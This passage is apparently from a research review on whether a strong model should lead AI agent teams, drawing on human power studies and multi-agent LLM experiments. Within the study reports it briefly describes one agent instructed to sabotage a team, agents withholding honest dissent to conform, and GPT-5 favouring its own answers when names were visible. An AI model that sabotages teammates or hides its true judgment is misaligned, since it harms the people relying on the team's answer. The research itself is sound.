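The last experiment tested whether reminding leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute would stop power from harming team decisions. Thirty-eight teams of four chose among three candidates for chief financial officer, and the best candidate looked poor unless members shared what they knew. Without the reminder, none of the nine teams whose leader had done the power task chose correctly, compared with five of the nine whose leader had not. With the reminder, 60% of teams chose correctly when the leader had done the power task and 50% when the leader had not. The reminder appeared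 to remove the harm, but the evidence that it changed the effect of power was weak (p = 0.08).

### Power as responsibility

De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, found that the effect of power depends on how people think about it. They first surveyed 49 supervisors and 54 of their subordinates. According to the subordinates, among supervisors who felt powerful, those who saw their power mainly as an opportunity took less advice than those who saw it mainly as a responsibility. Feeling more powerful was associated with taking less advice only among supervisors who saw power as an opportunity.

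De Wit and colleagues then ran an experiment with 217 people who held positions of power at work, mostly managers. Some wrote about power as a responsibility, some about power as an opportunity and some about their last working day. All received correct advice from a supposed expert. The responsibility group gave the advice 0.43 standard deviations more weight than the opportunity group did.

A third study is closer to the case of a strong final decider, because its participants had actual authority over the answer. De Wit and colleagues told 75 people that they had been made team captain because they did better on a test. Each captain made the final decision after hearing the estimates and reasons of a teammate, an actor who had supposedly done worse on the test. The captains' average weight of advice was 0.65 even though their adviser was apparently weaker, which is higher than people in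 the meta-analysis gave to advisers who seemed likely to be good. However, the advice was unusually persuasive, because it was always correct and came with a careful explanation. The study also had no group without power, so it does not show whether authority reduced advice taking.

Captains who read that they were "responsible for" the decision gave the advice 0.66 standard deviations more weight than those who read that they had the "opportunity" to make it. They were no less confident in their own estimates and felt no less powerful, but they thought the advice was more valuable. A decider can therefore become more receptive to advice without becoming less sure of itself. The groups given no particular view of power resembled the opportunity groups, and De Wit and colleagues take this as a sign that people see power as an opportunity by default.

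### How reliable is the evidence?

In most of these experiments, participants had no power over anyone. They recalled a time when they had power, and the researchers assumed the feeling lasted into the next task. To check this, See and colleagues asked participants how powerful they had felt in the situation they described. Their answers show that they followed the instructions, but not that they still felt powerful while estimating.

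The writing task may also do more than create a feeling of power. People who recall being in charge often also recall being competent, and writing about meals or groceries doesn't prompt a control group to do that. A better comparison would be with people who write about a success that gave them no power over others. In the Everest and hiring experiments, leaders in the power group also wrote about how to use their experience of power in the coming teamwork or about the influence they would have over the team. This may have encouraged them to dominate the discussion whether or not they felt powerful.

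Another reason for caution about the two papers by Tost, Gino and Larrick is that Harvard later found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct, which she denies. That finding alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with these two papers. The Many Co-Authors project asked 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in 138 papers came from, including whether she had helped collect them. It publishes their answers without checking them, so the answers can help readers trace the data but can't establish whether the data are sound.

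The two papers also report the most dramatic results, so the case should not rest on them. Without them, the evidence that power reduces advice taking comes mainly from See and colleagues. Their two experiments found that power lowers the weight of advice by about 0.06 to 0.09, but only one tested the effect on accuracy with realistic advice. De Wit and colleagues provide independent evidence that how people think about their power matters, but their experiments did not compare people with and without power. Feeling powerful probably makes people somewhat less willing to take advice, but the evidence that it makes their final judgments worse is much weaker.

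### When hierarchy helps

Evidence on the effects of hierarchy in general is mixed. Tost and colleagues (2013) cite reviews in which hierarchy motivates some people and improves coordination and cooperation. They also cite field studies in which teams with large differences in power learned less or had more political conflict. The net effect therefore depends on whether a team needs coordination more than it needs to hear what each member knows.

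The harm a domineering leader does also depends on whether the leader is the expert. In the 2013 experiments, no team member had more general expertise than the others, and because some information was unshared, a team would suffer if anyone dominated it. Tost and colleagues accept that a domineering leader may do less harm when they know much more than everyone else. They add that if the others have nothing to contribute, there is little reason to have a team.

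People can also defer to expertise when they can see it. The meta-analysis found that people moved more towards advisers who seemed likely to be good, and Tost and colleagues' 2012 paper cites similar findings from teams with knowledgeable members. A group that knows who its expert is can therefore benefit from hierarchy, because everyone can tell from the expert's title whose judgment deserves the most weight. The experiments on power show a danger mainly when the title or the feeling of power goes to someone no more accurate than the rest of the group.

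### What would have to be true of a model?

See and colleagues' explanation is that power makes people more confident but no more accurate, and that this confidence leads them to undervalue advice. We have no reason to assume that a language model feels powerful, but researchers can measure its confidence, for example by asking for a probability or by checking how consistently it repeats an answer, and test whether being in charge changes it.

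A direct test would give one model the same questions, first answers and advice several times, changing only a sentence in the prompt that says whether it has the final say. If the human mechanism carries over, telling the model it has the final say should make it more confident in its first answers, though they are no more accurate, and less willing to change them. Harmful overrides should also rise by more than harmful deference falls. Another version could describe the final say as a responsibility, to test whether the wording affects models as it affected the captains studied by De Wit and colleagues.

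The mechanism works only if the model has some sign of its authority, and a final decider may not get one. An aggregator's prompt may contain only several answers and a request for the best one, while the software treats the model's choice as final. The model may still weigh advice badly, but for reasons other than knowing it is in charge.

Unlike the people in these experiments, the strongest model usually gets the role because of its accuracy. See and colleagues assigned the writing tasks at random, so the high-power group had no good reason to be more confident, whereas a model with the best benchmark scores may have one. To separate the effect of the role from the effect of skill, researchers would need to put weaker models in charge too. If every model takes less advice when told that it has the final say, the role is at least partly responsible. If the strongest model takes equally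 little advice whatever its role, the cause is how it judges its own and other models' answers, and removing it as final decider would not make it take more advice.

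## How well do AI teams do when no member has the final say?

A fair test of putting a strong model in charge compares that team with the same models working as equals. Experiments have found mixed results for teams of equals, partly because researchers compare them with different baselines.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four agents. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then shared their answers and talked for four rounds, speaking in random order and reading everything the others had written. Finally, each agent answered individually again, and the majority's answer became the team's. No agent had a special role or an extra vote.

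### One expert among four

Some of the tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Lost at Sea is the same exercise after a fire on a yacht. Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it NASA's or the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. In a third task, Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the information everyone shares points to the wrong ranking. Only the expert has the facts that reveal the right one.

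The agents were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions. A random order would have an error of about 75 on the survival tasks and 5 on the election task.

| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
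|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A team can waste an expert's knowledge by not realising who the expert is, or by knowing and still not following its advice. To separate the two, Pappu and colleagues named the expert in some teams' prompts. Any improvement measures the loss from failing to identify the expert, and the remaining gap to the expert's solo score measures the loss from failing to use its knowledge. On the survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference, so nearly all the loss came from failing to use its knowledge. On the election task, naming the expert helped more, but the team still did much worse than the expert.

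The prompt instructed the agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking and to change an item only for a specific reason. An automatic search for better wording reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the best prompt it found instructed the agents to copy the expert exactly. That instruction effectively made the expert the final decider, and the team still did worse than the expert, whose error was 13.6.

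Four agents who all had the expert's notes did about as well as one, so discussion was not harmful in itself. It did harm when only one of the four had the notes. In one conversation about the Moon task, an agent wanted to rank a portable heater higher. The expert objected that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent called this a valid point but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Averaging opinions suits members of equal skill, but here the agents without the notes were guessing.

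Pappu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Pro to label compromise and deference in about 30 conversations per task. On the Moon and election tasks, teams fell further behind the expert the more often non-experts proposed compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69). They also did worse when the expert gave way, and better when the others deferred to it. On Lost at Sea, none of these correlations was statistically significant. Teams that disagree more to begin with have more occasions to compromise, so compromise may not be what caused the worse results. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is partly to blame, but did not test this.

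Larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three tasks. However, every added member was a non-expert, so the expert made up half of a team of two but only an eighth of a team of eight. Discussion did not make up for that, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding members who know something useful.

The same tendency to compromise may protect a team from a bad member. In another experiment, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, and the team's error barely changed. This evidence is weaker because there were only three runs per condition. No other member had expert notes, so the teams also had less accuracy to lose. A harder test would have the prompt name the saboteur as the expert, which is closer to what happens when a final decider goes wrong.

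### The benchmark losses

Pappu and colleagues also report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% on five standard benchmarks. The "best member" here is whichever model was right on each question, so the team is being compared with a ceiling, the share of questions that at least one member got right. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team scored 28.0% and the ceiling was 47.5%, a shortfall of 41.1% of the ceiling. The team was only one point behind GPT-5, its strongest member.

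| Accuracy on 100 questions | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Strongest member alone | Team told the expert for each question | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
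| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

On four of the benchmarks, the team trailed its strongest member by two points or less, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions. The loss was large only on MATH-500, where two of the four members were right less than 40% of the time. Much of that loss depended on the rules for discussion, and the team scored 71% when agents could opt out of a round if they had nothing to add.

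Discussion also beat a plain vote among the same models on all five benchmarks, and it doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 answered 29% of that exam's questions correctly, while the other three members answered 12.5% to 15% correctly, so in a plain vote they mostly outvoted GPT-5. The most likely explanation for the gain is that GPT-5 persuaded the others.

Naming the expert helped much more here than on the survival tasks. For each question, the prompt named a member that had answered correctly, if there was one. The team then beat its strongest member on four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling, so more of the gap came from failing to identify the expert than from failing to use it. Pappu and colleagues conclude the reverse overall. This method is not much help to a designer, though, because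 choosing whom to name required the answer key.

### Right answers lost in discussion

Other research finds less benefit from discussion. According to *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a majority vote over the agents' first answers accounts for most of the gains that earlier work had credited to debate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that three copies of one model, a group with no stronger member to persuade the others, do no better by deliberating than by pooling that model's independent estimates.

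Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed here from strongest to weakest. It compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. After debate, accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions and in seven on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but it rose in six on grade-school maths problems.

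Accuracy could also fall when the stronger model was in the majority. Two copies of Llama and one of Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on MMLU, while a single Llama scored 55.6%. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of Mistral lost at most about two points, which could be chance. The evidence that a weak member can mislead a stronger majority therefore comes mainly from the Llama team, whose majority was not very strong.

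Debate can improve on a group's vote and still do worse than one of its members alone, so the two baselines need to stay separate. In a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas, debate raised MMLU accuracy from the vote's 65.0% to 68.0%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

When agents changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by promising the agents a payoff for correct answers, but it did not help. The models were small and are now old. The debate prompt also included an instruction to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which may have encouraged agents to switch.

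More recent work also finds that AI teams often do worse than a lone correct member. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, ran thousands of three-agent discussions of a logic puzzle. When exactly one member started out right, the members' average final score was below that member's initial score in 46% to 51% of runs. This measure overstates how often a majority vote would fail, because a run counts as a loss even if two of the three members end up right. Human groups on the same kind of puzzle did no better by this measure. So the contrast Pappu and colleagues draw with human teams, which tend to follow an expert they can identify, may not hold when nobody knows who is right.

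Greater confidence does not necessarily stop a lone member from giving up a correct answer either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in panels of three similar AI judges, judges in a correct minority were more confident than those in a wrong one. They still abandoned the right answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it.

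### When can a correct minority win?

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation of why discussion sometimes corrects a wrong majority and sometimes doesn't. In their model, an agent that privately disagrees with the majority it sees either states the majority's answer, with probability *c*, or states its own. An agent that goes along with the majority comes to believe its answer with probability *a*. Visible disagreement also makes agents reconsider, and *γ* is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who believe the right answer by

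growth factor = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority grows only if this is above 1, which requires *c* to be below a critical rate:

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the critical rate is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% a round if agents withhold their disagreement 30% of the time, but if they withhold it 80% of the time, the minority shrinks by 28% a round and the group settles on the wrong answer.

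Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by privately asking each agent for its answer and recording what it told the others. As the theoretical model predicts, the further a team's withholding rate was above the critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion. Instructing agents to answer honestly increased the gain, and instructing them to value cohesion reduced it. Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. The agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the results may differ when agents can argue freely.

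### Four frontier models voting

The most encouraging results for equal status come from stronger models. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent either proposed an answer or voted for an existing one, and any new answer cancelled the votes so far. The agent whose answer won then read all the answers and wrote the final one, so the group did have a final writer, chosen by vote on each question.

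| Benchmark | Group | Strongest member | Weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.4% | 85.9% (Gemini) | 68.2% (Claude) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.0% | 87.4% (GPT-5) | 63.6% (Claude) |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 68.3% | 69.6% (Gemini) | 62.8% (Claude) |

The group roughly matched its strongest member, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. On GPQA, the group led by three questions out of 198. Its more practical advantage was that nobody had to know beforehand which model was best. A designer who put Gemini in charge because of its GPQA score would have chosen a model that scored 66.0% on IFEval, 22 points below the group.

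On 16 of the 25 GPQA questions that the group got wrong, at least one member had also answered correctly. One question was about which stars a telescope's instrument could detect. Only Claude, the weakest member, allowed for a star so bright that it would saturate the detector, but the group chose Gemini's wrong answer.

Tian and colleagues normally hid both the models' names and the votes already cast. Showing the names raised the rate at which GPT-5 voted for its own answer from 81.0% to 88.4%, and the share of questions its answers won from 29.8% to 40.9%. GPT-5 was not the most accurate member on this test. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%, and in every tie at least one agent had voted for itself. The software settled ties by the order in which the designer had listed the agents, so this arbitrary order decided more questions.

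Letting agents see votes as they were cast produced herding. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%, and some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their vote. Tian and colleagues do not report how either change affected accuracy. But both changes show that one member of a team of formal equals can become its leader by accident, because the member's name is visible or because its answer gets the first vote.

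### Voting or consensus?

A team of equals also needs a rule for ending the discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents to agree on an answer. Each team had three copies of a small Llama 3 model playing different experts. On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks.

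Voting's advantage in reasoning came almost entirely from two of the three tasks. It led by 26.4 points on MuSR and 13.1 on a reading comprehension test, but by only 0.2 on the third. On the reading test, voting did better on questions that the text could answer, while consensus did better on those it could not. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) notes that voting's overall lead there partly reflects the larger number of answerable questions. Voting teams also usually talked for longer, because voting began only after the third round and consensus teams usually agreed in the first or second.

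Approval voting lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. They often approved all of them, so 59% of discussions ended without a decision. Teams did better when Kaesberg and colleagues made the agents more independent of one another. On one reasoning task, having every agent draft its own answer first added 3.3 points on average, and letting agents see only one another's solutions, without discussion, added 7.4.

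Whether consensus or voting works better also depends on the models. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that consensus generally beat voting on legal reasoning among models with at least 30 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), but voting did better among models with about 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning without much criticism, and voting kept their judgments separate for longer.

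Whether voting or consensus is safer also depends on how many members are wrong. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams in which some agents had received false information. Voting was safer when a minority was misinformed, and consensus was safer when a majority was. The consensus rule was meant to give every agent a veto, but in these teams it in practice gave the last speaker the final say, because the answer depended on how that agent read the discussion. With one misinformed agent out of three, consensus did worse mainly when that agent spoke last.

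### What equal status costs and protects

Equal status hurts a team's performance most when one member has important information that the others can't check, as in the survival tasks. It also does harm when members compete for a shared resource. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents working for four different users each had a software fix to merge before a deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all of them. Teams of equals achieved 81% of the value of the best possible plan with Claude Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while a coordinator achieved 92% and 93%. The equals rarely put the most valuable fixes first. But a coordinator could avoid this failure to set priorities without being any better at judging who is right.

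In return, equal status limits the damage that one bad member can do, and the designer doesn't have to pick the best member in advance, which can be hard. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* found that the dominant expert varied by domain and that nobody could know beforehand which model it would be.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better-organised team can do much better than its strongest member. The teams learned from practice problems how to divide up roles and check one another's reasoning. On five mathematics and physics tests, they averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for the strongest member and 59.0% for the at-least-one-correct ceiling. They passed the ceiling because members repaired one another's partial solutions. However, one member still had the final say, since the model that had done best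 on the practice problems picked the final answer. The discussions had produced at least one right answer on 75.2% of the problems, so that model lost 8.5 points by picking wrong answers when right ones were available.

None of the studies of equal teams shows that putting the strongest model in charge would have recovered what the teams lost. On the five benchmarks in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, the team averaged 60.8% and its strongest member 63.8%, against a ceiling of 73.9%. If the strongest member had decided alone and ignored the others, it would have recovered about three of the thirteen missing points. To recover the rest, it would have had to recognise the questions where it was wrong and a weaker model was right, which made up 5% to 19% of the total, depending on the benchmark. In the survival tasks, the fixed expert was the expert because of its notes, so putting the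 model with the best benchmark scores in charge would have helped only if that model happened to hold the notes.

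## Does a team do better with its strongest model in charge?

Testing whether the strongest model should lead requires changing which model leads while keeping the rest of the team the same. Few experiments do exactly that. The closest ones either swap the orchestrator and its workers or try different orchestrators with the same workers.

Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, ran the largest study of team structure. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, including web research, financial analysis, office work and fixing software bugs. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. Centralized teams had an orchestrator and three workers. Decentralized teams had three peers who debated for three rounds. In independent teams, agents worked in parallel and their outputs were joined without being compared. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also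 let workers exchange some messages. Kim and colleagues aimed to give every arrangement the same total computing budget, so that no team could win just by doing more work.

In the main experiments, every member of a team was the same model, so a centralized team's orchestrator was no more capable than the agents it directed. On average, having an orchestrator made little difference. Centralized teams completed 46.3% of tasks, decentralized teams 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. The type of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, where agents can investigate different parts of a company at the same time, centralized teams scored 63.1%, decentralized teams 60.9% and single agents 34.9%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, centralized teams scored 28.2%, decentralized teams 33.2% and single agents 56.8%.

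Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a model can do about 45% of the tasks alone. It correctly predicted 94% of the results on two of the benchmarks. But the statistical evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the term in their analysis that measures this effect was no longer significant after they allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The term that remained significant shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

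### Swapping the orchestrator and the workers

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 100 web research questions. They paired GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the share of questions each team answered correctly. The scores for the all-strong teams are derived from the differences they report.

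| Team | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong orchestrator, three strong workers | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| Strong orchestrator, three weak workers | 19% | 37% | 18% |
| Weak orchestrator, three strong workers | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| Three strong peers | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Two strong peers and one weak | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| One strong peer and two weak | 51% | 48% | 37% |

In all three families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers' ability matters more than the orchestrator's. However, the swap also raises the number of strong models on the team from one to three, and the team scored only two to five points higher with the two extra strong models. With 100 questions, gaps of this size could easily be chance. Even if the swap had no effect, all three gaps would be in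 the same direction one time in four.

Comparing the mixed teams with the all-strong teams suggests the opposite conclusion. With OpenAI's models, replacing the strong orchestrator with a weak one lowered the team's score by 13 points, and replacing all three strong workers lowered it by 15. With Google's models, the drops were 14 and 19 points. For both companies' models, replacing the orchestrator therefore did nearly as much damage as replacing all three workers. With Anthropic's models, the drops were only one point and six.

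The Anthropic result is uncertain because Kim and colleagues give two different scores for the all-strong team. One of their charts shows 32%, which would be ten points below the team with a weak orchestrator and strong workers. They present this as a notable exception to the pattern in the other two families. But the differences in their table imply a score of 43%, one point above the same mixed team. The two scores may come from separate runs, but the exception is too uncertain to be evidence for putting a weaker model in charge.

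Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams, seven centralized and six decentralized. On average, the centralized teams scored 12.6 points below the all-strong teams (9.4 if the chart's figure for Anthropic is right), and the decentralized teams scored 2.0 points above them. Replacing strong models with weak ones can be expected to lower scores. But the seventh centralized team had only strong models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing three GPT-5 workers, and it had the lowest score of all, 17%. The same GPT-5 workers scored 21% under GPT-5 nano. Mixing models in a hierarchy may therefore cause problems of its own. Kim and colleagues did not tune their prompts for each model, so the models may have misread one another's instructions or reports.

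### Leader or peer?

A designer with one strong model can put it in charge of weak ones or let it debate them as an equal. In the same results, GPT-5 scored 19% as the leader of weak workers and 51% as their peer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37% as leader and 48% as peer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18% and 37%.

The teams were not identical, since the leader had three weak workers and the peer had two weak colleagues. Some of the difference also comes from the structure itself, because three GPT-5 peers beat an all-GPT-5 hierarchy by 16 points. But in every family, the gap between the two structures was larger when the other members were weak. This is probably because a strong peer does its own research and brings its findings to the debate, while a leader mostly divides up the question and works with what the others bring back. Putting the strongest model in charge may therefore leave most of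 the research to weaker models.

These scores do not show whether orchestrators rejected correct findings. Kim and colleagues also did not test a weak orchestrator with one strong worker and two weak ones. Comparing that team with one that has a strong orchestrator and three weak workers would show the effect of putting the strong model in charge, because both teams have the same mix of models.

### When the workers hardly matter

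In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. An orchestrator planned the work and gave the answer, while three workers searched the web, ran code and opened files. They tested workers with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often require such tools, and found that the orchestrator mattered much more than its workers.

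When an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters reasoned before acting, the three teams scored within one question of each other, at 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6%. Without that reasoning, they scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Letting only the workers reason helped much less, raising the score of the team with mid-sized workers from 12.7% to 15.8%.

Żywot and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the orchestrator's capacity. In their results, teams scored much higher when the orchestrator reasoned before delegating, but putting a larger model in charge brought no clear gain. When every agent reasoned, teams led by the 32-billion-parameter model scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, while the smaller orchestrator with workers of its own size scored 24.8%.

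The workers' size may have mattered so little because their jobs were narrow. Each worker received a short instruction and replied once. On a set of competition maths problems, the reasoning orchestrator stopped using workers, and the score rose from 20% to 55%. In Kim and colleagues' teams, each worker carried out several steps of research per round, so more depended on its judgment. The two studies are compatible if a worker's ability matters more when the orchestrator delegates more of the thinking.

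Orchestrators that did not reason sometimes relied too heavily on their workers. In one case, the model had the correct value of an identifier, but a web search returned a wrong one, and the team used it to calculate a wrong answer. On GPQA's science questions, adding workers lowered the small model's score from 44.9% to 42.4% when the orchestrator did not reason. Reasoning by the orchestrator raised the score to 58.6%, mostly without the workers' help, since their tool calls fell from 72 to five. Reasoning could also make an orchestrator overconfident. It sometimes searched for confirmation of a conclusion it had already reached, or decided that a source was unavailable without trying to open it.

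### Different orchestrators, same workers

Changing only the orchestrator while keeping the workers fixed is a cleaner way to test the effect of the model in charge. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models as orchestrator on 679 tasks, with seven workers that always ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Orchestrator | Tasks completed | Individual steps correct |
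|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 31.6% |

With GPT-5 in charge, the team completed fewer than half as many tasks as with GPT-4.1, even though GPT-5 has higher benchmark scores. Using Google's larger Gemini model instead of the smaller one made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right but completed far fewer tasks than either Gemini model, so accuracy on individual steps was not enough to ensure that tasks were completed.

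Zhu and colleagues blame a "Reasoning Trap". They argue that an orchestrator's own lengthy reasoning crowds out the other things it has to keep track of, which are the user's request, its instructions and long reports from several workers. When they set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%, still well below the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering and came first, so reasoning does not by itself make a model a bad orchestrator.

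This finding appears to contradict Żywot and colleagues, whose orchestrators did much better when they reasoned. One difference is that their orchestrator read a short summary of the team's progress instead of the full history. Without the summary, the maths score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, although the score on one retrieval test rose. Reasoning may help an orchestrator that has little to read but harm one that already has too much.

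The design of Zhu and colleagues' tasks may also have affected the ranking. Their software started from known answers and worked backwards to create the steps and simulated tool results leading to them. An orchestrator that took a different, sensible route might not have found the evidence it needed. GPT-5's low score is therefore a reason for caution about choosing an orchestrator by rank, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 leads badly in general.

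The strongest model had a clear lead in a different test. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten orchestrators choose workers from the same pool of models. To test leadership separately from knowledge, they barred each orchestrator from using tools or answering the task itself, and hid part of the task from it. GPT-5.4 came first on six of the eight tasks and averaged 50.5 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second with 43.5, and the small model Qwen3-30B was last with 25.2. The orchestrator can therefore make a large difference even when the pool of workers is the same, although some of that difference comes from which workers it picks.

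SwarmBench does not show whether GPT-5.4's team beat GPT-5.4 working alone, because only the worker models took the tests alone. One worker, Claude Haiku 4.5, also served as an orchestrator. It averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 when it led a team, but it was not clearly stronger than the other models in that team.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model rate how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. The orchestrators were rated lowest overall on combining the results. These ratings depend on the judging model, but they suggest that current orchestrators are weakest at the part of the job closest to making the final decision.

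An orchestrator's skill depends partly on the information it has about its workers. Gao and colleagues summarised what GPT-5.4 had learned from earlier runs, including each worker model's strengths and weaknesses, and gave these notes to four other orchestrators. Scores improved in 14 of 16 cases. On writing long surveys, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.4 with the notes, compared with 48.2 for GPT-5.4 without them. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so they may help less with unfamiliar work.

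### One-model rule against voting

Since the early days of multi-agent LLM systems, researchers have compared voting with letting one model decide. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) found that most systems used one of these two methods, and called letting one model decide "dictatorial". It criticised this lack of variety and looked to the theory of elections for alternatives.

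Gao and colleagues compared the two on four SwarmBench tasks. The voters were the models in the worker pool. The table also includes Claude Haiku 4.5's scores as an orchestrator because that model was also in the pool.

| Task (score out of 100) | Vote among the pool | Claude Haiku 4.5 in charge | GPT-5.4 in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about many documents | 34.9 | 40.4 | 48.8 |
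| Finding the cause of software failures | 0.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Writing long surveys | 36.8 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| Filling in tables from web research | 26.7 | 19.1 | 38.7 |

With GPT-5.4 in charge, the team beat the vote by 10 to 14 points on every task. But GPT-5.4 was not one of the voters, so this margin combines the effect of having a leader with the effect of adding a much stronger model. Haiku came from the same group as the voters, and with Haiku in charge, most of the advantage disappeared. Its team won on three tasks and lost on the fourth, averaging 25.5 points against 24.6 for the vote. This comparison still changes more than the decision rule, because an orchestrator also divides the work before it combines the results.

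### Why the benchmark leader may be the wrong choice

General benchmarks mostly measure how well a model answers questions by itself. In Kim and colleagues' study, a general index of model intelligence had a correlation of only 0.45 with average performance on the six agent benchmarks, which means it accounted for about 20% of the variation in performance. The estimate is rough because it is based on only nine models. GPT-5 mini scored 68 on the index and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47, but Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 of 20 software bugs, while GPT-5 mini fixed eight of the same 20.

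That correlation concerns agents working alone, and leading a team is even further from what the index measures. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models, all with an index of 75, on BrowseComp-Plus. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 45% of the questions and Gemini 3.0 Flash answered 34%, but when each led a team of its own copies, both scored 48%.

Benchmark rank still has some value, since SwarmBench's ranking put a leading model first and the smallest one last. But the ranking varied by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on writing long surveys and reviewing research papers from several perspectives, while the last-placed Qwen3-30B beat it on maths, 69 to 60. A designer can use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but would need to test each candidate as the orchestrator, with the intended workers and tasks, to know which leads best.

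### When one model's faults become the team's

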